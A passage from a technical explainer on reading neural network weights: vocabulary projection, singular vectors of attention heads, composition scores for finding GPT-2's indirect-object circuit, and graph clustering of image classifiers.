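A bell curve has a kurtosis of zero. If 1% of tokens had a score of one and the rest had zero, the kurtosis would be about 95. High kurtosis therefore means that a direction affects a few tokens strongly and has little effect on the others. Avrahamy and colleagues checked this measure on neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. In Llama-2-7B, the median neuron of this kind had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers. In OLMo-7B, the figure was 95%.

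ROTATE starts from a neuron's weight vector w and looks for a vector v of the same length that minimises

−λ log(1 + Kurt(z)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

where z now holds the token scores of v. The first term rewards a sharply peaked word list, the second keeps v close to the original, and λ sets the balance. Once the search settles, the method hides the tokens that stood out and starts again, which forces it to find something new. It does this 50 times per weight vector, and Avrahamy and colleagues call the results vocabulary channels. For one neuron in Gemma-2-2B, the channels of a single read vector include one for "ride" and "riding", one for "platform" and one for "school".

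Since ROTATE selects for readable lists, their readability can't count as evidence that they describe the neuron. The evidence has to come from running the model. Avrahamy and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and ran two main tests:

- **Faithfulness.** A language model wrote 40 sentences to fit a channel's description and 40 that did not. The channel passed if the neuron responded significantly more to the first set. Depending on the layer, 46 to 71% of ROTATE's channels passed.
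- **Completeness.** A language model saw a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the matching channel's description out of five. It was right 49 to 60% of the time.

The main baseline used the sparse autoencoder features closest to the neuron's weights. It scored 33 to 49% on faithfulness and 36 to 49% on completeness. Random descriptions scored 20% on completeness, as expected with five options, but 17 to 25% on faithfulness, where a significance test at the 5% level should pass only about 5%. Presumably the sentences written to fit a theme also differed from the neutral ones in other ways. ROTATE scores well above random descriptions on faithfulness, but a pass rate of 46% is less impressive given how often random descriptions pass.

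Avrahamy and colleagues tried two simpler ways to split the neurons in Gemma. Treating each successive 50 of a neuron's top tokens as a channel gave a faithfulness of only 10%. A standard statistical method that, like ROTATE, maximises kurtosis gave 25% when applied to the embeddings of tokens similar to the neuron. Neither comparison is with SVD, so it remains open whether ROTATE's channels are better than the singular vectors of a whole MLP matrix.

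Ablation gave clearer results. Removing a channel from a neuron's read vector brought the neuron's activation close to zero on inputs that matched that channel and left it nearly unchanged on inputs that matched other channels.

ROTATE finds the channels without any text, but the language model that described them saw each channel's top 50 tokens together with inputs that activated it, drawn from two million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. In a further experiment, a judge compared combined descriptions of whole neurons in Llama. On inputs that ranked between 100th and 500th in how strongly they activated the neuron, ROTATE's descriptions won 63 to 69% of comparisons with the strongest activation-based ones. On the 100 strongest inputs, they nearly tied with a simpler baseline that combines a neuron's top inputs with its word list. Activation-based descriptions concentrate on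 a neuron's most extreme responses, so weights may well help describe the more ordinary ones, but the winning descriptions used both weights and activating inputs.

ROTATE can only find directions that noticeably affect particular words. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons track a token's position or adjust the model's confidence, using directions that barely affect any particular word.

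### A readable direction is not yet a subnetwork

Because of the same limitation, vocabulary projection can miss induction heads, the best-known circuit in language models. Millidge and Black had much less success with QK matrices than with OV matrices, and suggest that this is because what QK matrices compute has little to do with the meaning of words. An induction head, for example, follows the same copying rule whatever the current token is. A list of words describes such a rule poorly, so someone relying on vocabulary projection could look through the head's QK vectors and find nothing of interest.

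Even a perfectly readable vector describes only one step of a computation. The fire vector shows that head 3 of layer 22 can promote words about fire, but not which earlier parts supply the signal, when the head attends to it, or whether other heads do the same job. Millidge and Black found that deleting one vector from one head or MLP rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because the computation is spread across many layers.

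Singular vectors can still be useful as the parts of a subnetwork. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) use them to divide heads and MLPs into smaller units, and test this on tasks that circuit researchers already use. In one task, the model must complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They find that a single head or MLP can contain several independent computations, so a circuit diagram made of whole heads may be too coarse. Dividing the heads more finely doesn't show how the parts connect, and finding those connections requires comparing what one head writes with what a later head reads.

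## When singular vectors match the model's features

Comparing heads through their singular vectors makes sense only if the vectors correspond to something the model uses. Superposition makes this doubtful, since a head's few perpendicular singular vectors cannot match thousands of overlapping features one to one.

A commenter on Millidge and Black's post suggested why singular vectors might still match features in attention heads. A head's matrices have low rank, so each head may deal with only a few of the model's features, and a few feature directions can easily be nearly perpendicular to each other even if all of them can't.

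### Nearly equal singular values

Another commenter pointed out a problem that would remain even with few features. If two singular values both equal s, their two pieces add up to

s(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ)

When two singular values are equal, rotating their two left singular vectors within their plane, and their two right singular vectors by the same angle within theirs, leaves the matrix unchanged. The matrix therefore determines the two planes, but not a unique pair of singular vectors in each. If the values are only nearly equal, the vectors are unique in theory, but a small change in the weights can mix them.

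For example, the matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has singular directions along the axes. Changing both zeros to 0.01 turns these directions by about 32 degrees. If the larger singular value were 3 instead of 1.01, the same change would turn them by 0.3 degrees.

"Noise" here means chance variation in training, such as the order of the training texts, since the SVD of a finished model can be computed almost exactly. If a slightly different run would have mixed two singular vectors, there is little reason to interpret either one separately.

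The commenter was worried because, in a graph in the post, nearly all the singular values of one OV matrix seemed to be either about 10 or about 0. According to the reply, the graph was misleading because it included the near-zero values beyond the 64th, which made the differences among the rest hard to see on a logarithmic scale. With only the first 64 plotted, the values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none looked close enough to its neighbours to cause the problem.

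This deals with the worst case, but the gaps between values are still small. If 64 values are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 0.6, each is only about 4% smaller than the one before, and the last two differ by less than 0.03. Near the bottom of the list, it is probably safer to interpret neighbouring vectors as a group.

### A toy model with an attention head

Several groups had reported that the singular vectors of attention heads match features, but gave little explanation of why. Franco and colleagues looked for an explanation in a toy model small enough that they could observe both the features and the singular vectors.

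Each feature in the toy model has its own direction. For every token, the experimenters switch features on at random and give them random strengths, and the token's vector is the sum of the active directions, scaled by these strengths. Training has two aims:

- **Reconstruction.** The model must recover the strength of every feature from the token's vector. Overlapping directions make this harder.
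- **Attention.** A single head compares a query token with several key tokens. It should attend to a key if the query contains a certain feature and the key contains that feature's partner.

Training adjusts the feature directions and the head's weights together. With 20 features in 10 dimensions and no head, the features settled into ten pairs pointing in opposite directions. Franco and colleagues then added a head that had to respond to one query feature and one key feature. After training, the head's QK matrix had a single large singular value, with one singular vector along the query feature and the other along the key feature. These two features had also moved to right angles to the other 18, which had to share the remaining eight dimensions.

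A larger model had 100 features in 50 dimensions, and its head had to respond to 20 pairs of features with different strengths. All 40 features in these pairs also aligned with singular vectors, and the pairs with the highest target scores had the largest singular values. In another version with rotary position encoding, features still matched the singular vectors of the unrotated QK matrix.

In a run with four pairs, the first singular vector reached its feature around step 1,500 of 10,000. The second kept moving until about step 4,000, and then its feature abruptly shifted towards a right angle with the first feature. So the match between singular vectors and features arises partly because the features move, and they move because that makes reconstruction easier.

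Features in a real model probably can't do this for every head. GPT-2 small has 144 heads with up to 64 query directions each, or up to 9,216 in total, and they all read from a stream of 768 dimensions. A feature at right angles to everything else one head responds to may well overlap with what another head responds to. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one head.

They also tried giving a head more pairs than its rank allows. With a rank of 5 and up to 10 pairs, the pairs with the highest target scores still had a singular vector each, but the lowest-scoring pairs all shared the last one, so the head could no longer distinguish them. If real heads behave the same way, superposition will mostly affect the directions with the smallest singular values.

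### Why the match is usually inexact

The toy results come with a theorem about the case of one pair. Put all the features that can occur in the query into a matrix X, one per column, and those that can occur in the key into Y. Ideally, the head would give a score of 1 to the pair x₁ and y₁ and a score of 0 to every other pair. With more features than dimensions this is generally impossible, but the best approximation in the least-squares sense is

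Ω = Σ_X⁻¹ x₁ y₁ᵀ Σ_Y⁻¹, where Σ_X = XXᵀ and Σ_Y = YYᵀ

Σ_X and Σ_Y describe how the features spread over the space, much as a covariance matrix does. Theorem 1 covers a head that learns to reproduce the attention pattern of a rank-one matrix whose singular vectors are Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and Σ_Y⁻¹y₁, scaled to length one. Franco and colleagues call these vectors the whitened features. The theorem shows that the training loss has only one minimum, which is the target matrix itself. This proves that training recovers the whitening, but because the whitening is already part of the target, it doesn't prove that a head with a different target would learn it.

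An example with two features in a plane shows what whitening does. Let x₁ be (1, 0) and x₂ be (0.6, 0.8). A head that should respond to x₁ and ignore x₂ has to read a direction at right angles to x₂, such as (0.8, −0.6). The whitening formula gives the same direction. This singular vector is 37 degrees away from x₁, even though the head separates the two features perfectly. It is the best direction for detecting x₁ when x₂ may also be present, but it is a noticeably wrong estimate of x₁ itself.

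The two directions coincide if the features are evenly spread, meaning Σ_X is a multiple of the identity matrix. The ten opposite pairs in the toy model meet this condition, but GPT-2's features don't seem to. Franco and colleagues estimated the unevenness from sparse autoencoders, using 24,576 directions for each layer of GPT-2 small. On a scale where zero is perfectly even, the layers ranged from about 10 to 55. A second theorem in the paper bounds the mismatch for uneven features, but when queries and keys are equally uneven, it applies only if their unevenness is below about 0.2.

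They therefore tested strong unevenness by experiment. They froze the toy model's features, stretched them along a random direction by amounts covering GPT-2's range, and trained only the head. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest singular vector stayed above 0.75, which they consider good alignment.

A cosine of 0.75 is only a modest match. It corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees, and in ten dimensions even a random direction has an average cosine of about 0.6 with the closest of ten perpendicular vectors. Multiplying the singular vectors by Σ_X to undo the whitening improved the match considerably. In a real model, though, Σ_X can't be computed from the head's weights and has to be estimated from activations.

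### Testing the match in real heads

Nobody has a list of a real model's features to compare with its singular vectors, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the match. The SVD splits the score that a head gives to a query vector r and a key vector s into one term per pair of singular vectors:

rᵀΩs = Σₖ σₖ (r·uₖ)(vₖ·s)

A term is large only if the query contains the direction uₖ and the key contains the paired direction vₖ. If singular vectors match features and a head attends to a token because of one or two features, then one or two terms should make up most of the score. Franco and colleagues call this sparse attention decomposition. They decomposed the attended token's score minus the average score of the other tokens, because softmax depends only on differences between scores.

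They tested this on Pythia-160M, a small language model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The prompts came from indirect object identification, the task about Mary and John, and the heads were ones that earlier research had linked to that task. Early in training, the score was spread over many terms. By the end, one to four terms were typically enough to reach the full score. In GPT-2, over 128 prompts, a small number of terms was also enough for most of the heads, though the number varied between them.

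The most useful part of the experiment is its control, in which Franco and colleagues kept Pythia's singular values but rotated the singular vectors at random. The sparsity disappeared, so it can't simply be due to a few large singular values, and the particular directions SVD picks matter. Millidge and Black's word lists had no such control.

The count of one to four terms probably makes the scores look simpler than they are, because positive and negative terms can cancel. If the terms were 5, 4, −4 and −3, the total would be 2, and the first term alone would exceed it even though all four are large. The scores also became sparser during training under a second measure, which uses the absolute sizes of the terms and so isn't affected by cancellation.

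Sparse scores are only indirect evidence that singular vectors match features. Franco and colleagues mention that some singular vectors may line up with a direction shared by many features, which could also produce a large term. Some heads in Pythia showed much less sparsity than others, perhaps because they respond to more features.

### Large singular values and important directions

In several of the Pythia heads, the largest terms belonged to some of the smallest singular values. This can happen because a direction's effect depends on both its singular value and how much of that direction the input contains.

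Suppose a matrix scales one direction by 3 and another by 1. If the input's variance is 0.01 along the first direction and 100 along the second, the output variances are 3² × 0.01 = 0.09 and 1² × 100 = 100. The first direction has the larger singular value, but the second accounts for more than a thousand times as much of the variation in the output.

Although the input variances have to come from data, the weights may contain hints about which small singular values matter. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, looked for these hints by comparing trained matrices with random ones. The Marchenko-Pastur law gives the range of singular values to expect from a large matrix of independent random numbers. For an m-by-n matrix, where m is no larger than n and the entries have standard deviation s, the range is

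s√n (1 − √(m/n)) to s√n (1 + √(m/n))

If a 768-by-3,072 MLP matrix has random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, its singular values fall between about 0.55 and 1.66. Weights start out random, so a singular value outside this range suggests that training produced it. In a square matrix the lower limit is zero, so only large values can fall outside the range.

Staats and colleagues applied this to BERT (an older Google language model), the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and Llama-3.1-8B. Query matrices had clear outliers above the range, while the attention-output matrices mostly looked random. In all three models, some MLP matrices also had outliers *below* the range.

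To test whether the outliers were meaningful, the researchers ran text through the models and computed the covariance matrix of each layer's inputs. They compared the singular vectors with the eigenvectors of this matrix, which are the directions along which the inputs vary independently. In one of BERT's MLP matrices, singular vectors at both ends of the spectrum had a cosine above 0.5 with their closest eigenvector, compared with about 0.12 expected by chance in 768 dimensions. The overlap was much lower for singular vectors in the middle of the spectrum.

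Deleting singular values gave more direct evidence. Staats and colleagues deleted a tenth of the singular values at a time from all of Pythia's matrices of one type and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Deleting the largest tenth did the most damage. But in the MLP matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting a tenth from the middle, so keeping only the largest singular values would discard some that matter for predicting text.

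*Small Singular Values Matter* also argues that fine-tuning relies heavily on small singular values. Deleting the smallest tenth from BERT after fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions sharply reduced accuracy, but deleting the same tenth before fine-tuning made little difference. This comparison is hard to interpret, though, because fine-tuning may repair earlier damage. The paper's 2025 version reports that after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum.

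A matrix that looks random can also be important. Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, freezing the first two layers of one at their random starting values. In both networks, they deleted singular values from those layers until 80% of their total was gone. The fully trained network's accuracy fell only from 53.5% to about 50%, but the frozen one's fell from 46% to chance. Its later layers had presumably learned to use those exact random weights. The Marchenko-Pastur comparison can therefore help find what training changed, but it can't show which weights are safe to ignore.

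### Choosing directions by task

One can also choose directions by how much they matter for a task, rather than by their singular values. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad and colleagues took the SVD of the matrices in every head and MLP of GPT-2 small, and gave each direction a mask, an adjustable number between 0 and 1. They ran the model on prompts for one task and adjusted the masks to keep its predictions close to the original model's while shrinking as many masks as possible. In the OV and MLP matrices, a mask of zero feeds the direction activations from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer, while in the QK matrices it removes the direction.

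With 9% of its directions, the model was right 70% of the time on the Mary-and-John task, compared with 79% for the full model. With 3% of its directions, it chose correctly between "he" and "she" 75% of the time, compared with 77% for the full model. The method worked less well when the model had to complete a year so that it was later than one already mentioned. The exact-match rate was 33% on that task, against 77% and 86% on the other two. The chosen directions preserved the model's predictions much better than those with the largest singular values did.

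The pronoun task shows that singular values can be misleading about which directions matter. The top direction of head 7 in layer 11 has a singular value of 22.07, and its word list starts with "herself" and "Her", but its mask ended up almost at zero. Its average activation was 0.755 on prompts about men and 0.774 on prompts about women, so it pushes towards "her" about equally in both cases.

The top direction of head 9 in layer 10 has a singular value of only 9.15, but its activation averages −0.273 for men and 0.652 for women. Multiplying the difference between the two averages by the singular value gives about 8.5 for this direction, compared with about 0.4 for the previous one. The previous direction may still matter on other kinds of text, since a mask only measures importance for the task used to fit it.

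Ahmad and colleagues then tried to reverse the model's choice of pronoun. They replaced the activations of the gender directions with the averages for the opposite gender, and also multiplied the singular values by a factor. At high factors, nearly all predictions flipped. For prompts about men, the right pronoun's score before softmax minus the wrong pronoun's went from about 2.5 to −42. This shows that the directions can control the pronoun, but it is weaker evidence that they normally do, because pushing the model hard enough along almost any direction that favours "she" should have a similar effect.

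They also looked inside head 6 of layer 9, one of the heads that copy the right name in the Mary-and-John task. Three of the directions in its QK matrix behave quite differently:

- The first responds very strongly to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Other heads have a similar direction.
- The seventh separates names from actions. In one prompt it gives "Jerry" 2.87 and "Mary" 2.78, but "went" −4.33 and "gave" −4.17.
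- The 28th responds to names, and often more strongly to the first mention. "Kevin" scores 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second.

A researcher who looked only at the top few singular vectors would have missed the 28th. The labels are less certain than the numbers, because the prompts all have similar structures. A direction that seems to separate names from actions might respond to something else that differs between them, such as their grammatical role. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge having no formal justification for treating each singular direction as a separate function. The head adds up the contributions of all its directions before softmax, so where it attends depends on their sum, even if each direction has a clear meaning.

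## Finding a known GPT-2 circuit from attention weights

The Mary-and-John task is a good test of whether weights show how heads connect, because researchers already knew most of the heads that GPT-2 small uses for it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) had identified them by running the model and changing its activations. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (*Talking Heads*, 2024) then looked in the weights for the same connections between these heads.

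### The heads that solve the task

In this task, indirect object identification, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. One way to find the right name is to list the names so far, cross out any that occur twice, and output the remaining one.

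The heads that Wang and colleagues found do roughly this. Their circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and three of the classes do most of the work. (In the usual notation, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.)

- **Duplicate-token heads**, such as 3.0, act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is a repeat.
- **Inhibition heads** (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) act at the last word of the prompt. They attend to the second "John", pick up this signal and write a vector that makes the mover heads attend less to "John".
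- **Mover heads** (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) also act at the last word. They attend to an earlier name and copy it to the output.

Induction heads and the previous-token heads that feed them also help to detect the repeated name.

Wang and colleagues found the connections by working backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence, but replaced what one head sends to one later part with what it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names. If this reduced the model's preference for "Mary", the connection mattered. They measured the preference as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" before softmax, which averages 3.56.

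The circuit is good enough to test other methods against, but it is incomplete. With every head outside it frozen at its average output, the model keeps 87% of its preference for the right name. But when Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, choosing heads that would expose differences between them, the two differed by up to 3.09 points. Removing all three mover heads reduced the preference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A head outside the circuit may therefore still play a part.

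### Query, key and value composition

An earlier head can affect a later one in three ways, depending on which of the later head's inputs its output enters:

- **Query composition** changes what the later head looks for from the current position. Inhibition heads affect mover heads like this.
- **Key composition** changes which earlier positions match what the later head is looking for. This is how a previous-token head affects an induction head.
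- **Value composition** changes what the later head copies from the position it attends to. Duplicate-token heads affect inhibition heads in this way.

Each has its own matrix product. Let W be the earlier head's OV matrix. The later head's read matrix R is W_QKᵀ for query composition, W_QK for key composition and W_OV for value composition. The composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced, is

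C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The post *formalizing composition* explains why the score always lies between 0 and 1: the norm of a product is never larger than the product of the norms.

If each part uses only one direction, the score is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A part that writes along (1, 0) has a score of 1 with a part that reads (1, 0), 0.6 with one that reads (0.6, 0.8), and 0 with one that reads (0, 1). For whole heads, Wang shows in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* that C² is an average of the squared cosines between each write direction of the earlier head and each read direction of the later one, with more weight on directions with larger singular values.

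### Why whole-head scores miss known links

Merullo and colleagues first computed the score for pairs of whole heads already known to interact. These pairs did not reliably score higher than pairs with a random head.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) had a similar problem with composition scores. They trained a model with two layers of eight heads on short sequences of images and labels, in which it had to find the earlier image that matched the last one and copy its label. To see which heads were connected, they switched off all but one head in each layer and measured the model's accuracy. This showed clearly that several first-layer heads fed several second-layer heads. The composition scores still showed the strongest links, but Singh and colleagues describe the results as much noisier overall.

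Merullo and colleagues cite this as evidence that the score gets noisy in larger models, but size can't be the explanation because the model's residual stream has only 64 dimensions. Part of the noise may come from Singh and colleagues' use of the separate output, key and value matrices. Unlike the QK and OV products, these matrices can change without affecting what a head does.

A more general reason for missed links is that the score averages over all of a head's directions. Suppose two heads in a 768-dimensional stream each use 64 directions with equal singular values. If the heads are unrelated, their score will be about 0.036, the typical cosine between random directions in such a large space. If one write direction exactly matches one read direction and the rest remain unrelated, the score rises only to 0.039. The table also shows the results of splitting the earlier head into its 64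 SVD pieces and scoring each piece against the whole later head.

| Directions the heads share | Whole-head score | Score of a matching piece | Score of an unrelated piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | – | 0.036 |
| One | 0.039 | 0.125 | 0.036 |
| All 64 | 0.125 | 0.125 | – |

With one shared direction, the matching piece scores more than three times as high as the others, but the whole-head score barely changes. The numbers would differ for real heads, which have unequal singular values, but averaging can still easily hide a narrow link.

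The choice of measure also matters, especially for the highest-ranked pairs, which are the only ones someone looking for a circuit would examine. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares the composition score with a measure of how much two heads' subspaces overlap, regardless of their singular values. Across all head pairs in GPT-2 small, the rank correlations between the two measures are 0.84 to 0.89, but among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, they are between −0.25 and 0.19. Selecting pairs that rank high on at least one measure itself lowers the correlation, so the lower figures exaggerate the disagreement.

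### Scoring one component at a time

Merullo and colleagues therefore used SVD to split the heads into components and scored the components separately. They write 8.6.2 for component 2 of head 8.6. They count from zero, so this component has the third-largest singular value.

This made the links much clearer. Component 8.6.2's score with the QK matrix of mover head 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for its head. If the 64 scores followed a bell curve, the highest would typically be two to three standard deviations above the average. All four inhibition heads had a dominant component of this kind. For value composition, two components of the duplicate-token head 3.0 stood out from the rest when scored with the inhibition component 7.9.6.

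A high score only shows that one head could affect another. To test whether the model uses these components, Merullo and colleagues deleted them by setting their singular values to zero, then ran the edited model on indirect object sentences. They measured the effect with an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the component with the highest composition score generally reduced the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, but changing head 7.3 had little effect.

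The reduction was 7 to 14% even though each edit removed only one of 64 components from one of four heads that do similar work. A more demanding test kept one component in each inhibition head and removed the rest. The inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when the kept components were chosen by composition score, and to 0.04 when they were the ones with the largest singular values.

To find out what the signal means, Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the write direction of component 8.10.1. Scaling the direction one way made head 9.9 avoid the first name in the sentence, and scaling it the other way made it avoid the second, whichever name was the repeat. Components without a high score, and randomly chosen heads, had no such effect. The component therefore signals a name's position rather than its identity. This agrees with Wang and colleagues,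 who had found from activations that inhibition heads send both kinds of signal but that the position signal has the larger effect.

These experiments measured the attention of one mover head, and a change in that attention need not change the model's answer. Merullo and colleagues therefore took pairs of nearly identical sentences with different answers, and copied the activations along the inhibition directions from one sentence to the other. This removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the right name, and made it choose the other name in 35% of cases. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* had trained a single direction specifically for this purpose, which achieved 111.5% and 45.1%. The directions taken from the weights came reasonably close to the trained one, which is probably the paper's best evidence that they are important.

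### The same components on another task

Wang and colleagues had identified the inhibition heads using sentences with two names. To see whether the same components matter on another task, Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects to buy, followed by a shuffled list with one object missing, and asked it to name the missing one. The inhibition heads were very active here too, and attended to the repeated objects.

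Changing one component in each of three heads could direct head 9.9 to any object on the list, at least for short lists, whereas changing a component in only one head could not. Each object had its own region in the three-dimensional space of settings for these components. With around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up, which may help explain why the model does worse on longer lists.

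Choosing good settings raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%, and raised accuracy on eight-object lists to about what the unedited model achieves with four. The experimenters chose the settings according to the position of the correct answer, so the improvement shows that the components can control which object the model names, but doesn't provide a way to improve accuracy when the answer is unknown. The result still matters for generalisation, because components chosen by their weights controlled behaviour on prompts quite unlike the original sentences.

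### Links that use many directions

The method did not work for key composition. Merullo and colleagues tested the link between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, which Wang and colleagues had included in the circuit, but no component of 4.11 stood out.

Yet this link is easy to find with whole-head scores. In Wang's 2026 map of GPT-2 small, which compares scores across the whole model, head 4.11 ranks first for key composition with every induction head. The last row of the table suggests how both results can be true. If two heads share many directions, the whole-head score is high, but every component scores about equally well, so none is an outlier.

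This link plausibly uses many directions, because an induction head has to recognise which of about 50,000 tokens came before each position, whereas the inhibition signal in these sentences only has to distinguish the first name from the second. If this explanation is right, splitting heads into components helps find narrow links, and whole-head scores are better for broad ones. Someone exploring an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which kind to look for.

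Models with rotary position encoding are also harder to score because they have no single QK matrix. Merullo and colleagues did not compute query or key composition for such models. To look for inhibition in Pythia-160m, which uses rotary encoding, they first used path patching to find one inhibition head, 6.6, and the mover head it affects, 9.5. Head 6.6 also sends its signal mainly through one component. The value composition score, which doesn't use the QK matrix, showed a strong link between an induction head and that same component.

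### Searching for the rest of the circuit

So far, Merullo and colleagues had looked only at pairs of heads they already knew to be connected. In an appendix, they tried to find the circuit using composition scores alone. They started from component 7.9.6 and scored it against the earlier heads that might feed it and the later heads that might read from it. The known circuit heads stood out more clearly than with whole-head scores. The main text of *Talking Heads* describes the result as almost the full circuit, and the appendix describes it as a large chunk of the circuit.

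Merullo and colleagues judged the search by eye, so it is hard to say how well it worked. They circled the known heads on a plot of the scores and reported that they stood out "qualitatively". They set no threshold and did not count how many heads outside the circuit scored as high. A fairer test would rank all the candidates by score and count how many known heads appear near the top, preferably with a cutoff chosen before seeing where the known heads rank.

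The search also depended on data in a less obvious way. Here is where data entered each step:

1. **Finding.** The scores came from the weights alone, but 7.9.6 was a sensible place to start only because path patching had shown that head 7.9 was an inhibition head.
2. **Interpreting.** The heads' roles came from Wang and colleagues' experiments on activations. Merullo and colleagues worked out the position signal by intervening while the model ran.
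3. **Checking.** Deleting components and changing their outputs both required running the model on prompts.

Without a starting point, the same search would have to cover every component of every head. Some components would score highly with a later head by chance, or because of connections unrelated to the task.

Activation-based searches can also miss parts of this circuit. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that edge attribution patching, a fast method that estimates how much each connection contributes to the answer, leaves out some inhibition heads when researchers ask for a small circuit, because their individual contributions look too small even though they matter as a group. A search through the weights doesn't depend on these contributions, so it may well miss different heads.

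### Head 8.3

Merullo and colleagues then looked for connections that nobody had described. For each head before layer 9, they found the component with the highest score for query composition with head 9.9. Four heads outside the known circuit (6.1, 6.2, 6.7 and 8.3) had high scores. Component 8.3.0 scored higher than any component of any other head, including the four inhibition heads. Either the earlier work had missed a real connection, or the highest scores were misleading.

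To find out what head 8.3 does, they ran the model on web text and looked for places where the head gave most of its attention to a single token. It often seemed to attend to words that could plausibly come next. They tested this with 84 pairs of verbs and nouns, in prompts such as "I see the pork. I am eating" and "I see the pork. I am drinking". The head gave about 35% of its attention to the noun when the noun suited the verb, and about 5% when it didn't. It is not a mover head, because it never passed a test of whether a head copies the token it attends to. It also doesn't seem to be an inhibition head, since deleting component 8.3.0 changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01.

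The experiment on verbs and nouns gives a fairly clear idea of what 8.3 attends to. The composition score, however, had predicted that 8.3's output would affect where 9.9 attends. To test this, Merullo and colleagues multiplied the component's write direction by −1,000 and added the result to the residual stream. Head 9.9's attention to the token that 8.3 had attended to rose from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect was inconsistent across examples. The change to the stream was also very large. In the experiment with lists of objects, they had multiplied the inhibition components' directions by at most 100.

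They suggest that multi-token phrases may have hidden some of the effect. In a phrase like "the corridor", head 8.3 attends to "corridor", but head 9.9 would have to start with "the" to copy the whole phrase, so the test would count the right behaviour as a failure. Repeating the test on single-token answers, with other components of head 8.3 as controls, would show whether this explains the weak result.

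## Clustering the neurons of image classifiers

Graph clustering can search a network's weights without a known component to start from, whereas Merullo and colleagues needed a known attention head to find the rest of its circuit in GPT-2. It treats the whole network as a graph and looks for groups of neurons that connect strongly to each other and weakly to everything else. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) asked whether trained image classifiers divide into such groups more easily than chance would predict. In a second 2021 paper, most of the same researchers tested whether the groups have functions. Both papers study models that are small by current standards, but they compare weight-based and activation-based methods unusually directly.

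### From weights to clusters

In a fully connected network, every neuron is a node in the graph, including the input pixels and the outputs. Edges connect neurons in adjacent layers, and each edge's strength is the absolute value of the weight between the two neurons. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, each node is a channel (the output of one filter at all positions). The strength of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values in the slice of the filter that connects them. The graph leaves out biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs.

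The degree of a node is the sum of its edges, and the volume of a group is the sum of its nodes' degrees. To score a division into k groups, Filan and colleagues use the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = W₁/vol₁ + W₂/vol₂ + … + W_k/vol_k

where Wᵢ is the total strength of the edges that leave group i and volᵢ is the group's volume. A low n-cut means that the groups are well separated. Without the division by volume, the best score would often come from splitting off a single weakly connected neuron.

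In a chain of four nodes, a–b–c–d, with edge weights of 1, 0.1 and 1, the degrees are 1, 1.1, 1.1 and 1. If we split the chain into ab and cd, only the middle edge crosses, and each group has a volume of 2.1. The n-cut is 0.1/2.1 + 0.1/2.1, or about 0.095. If we split it into ac and bd, all three edges cross and the n-cut is 2.1/2.1 + 2.1/2.1 = 2.

A real network has far too many possible divisions to try them all, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which finds a good division without guaranteeing the best one:

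1. Put the edges in a matrix A and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D.
2. Compute the graph Laplacian, L = D − A, and divide each row by that node's degree.
3. Find the k eigenvectors of the result with the smallest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor.) Each eigenvector has one number per node, so every node now has k coordinates.
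4. Group nodes with similar coordinates using k-means, which alternates between assigning each point to the nearest of k centres and moving each centre to the average of its points.

This works because eigenvectors with small eigenvalues have similar values at nodes joined by strong edges. For the chain, the first eigenvector is (1, 1, 1, 1), which doesn't distinguish the nodes. The second is about (1, 0.91, −0.91, −1), so k-means puts a with b and c with d.

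Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's edge strength that leads out of it. For the better split of the chain, this is about 5%. Filan and colleagues mostly used 12 clusters. Assigning neurons to these at random would put about eleven twelfths of each cluster's edge strength on edges leaving it, for an n-cut of about 11.

### Trained networks and their shuffled copies

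Any graph with uneven edges has some divisions that are better than others. To see whether a network's n-cut was unusually low, Filan and colleagues made 50 copies of the network, randomly shuffled the weights within each layer of each copy, and clustered the copies. For convolutional networks, they shuffled the edges between channels.

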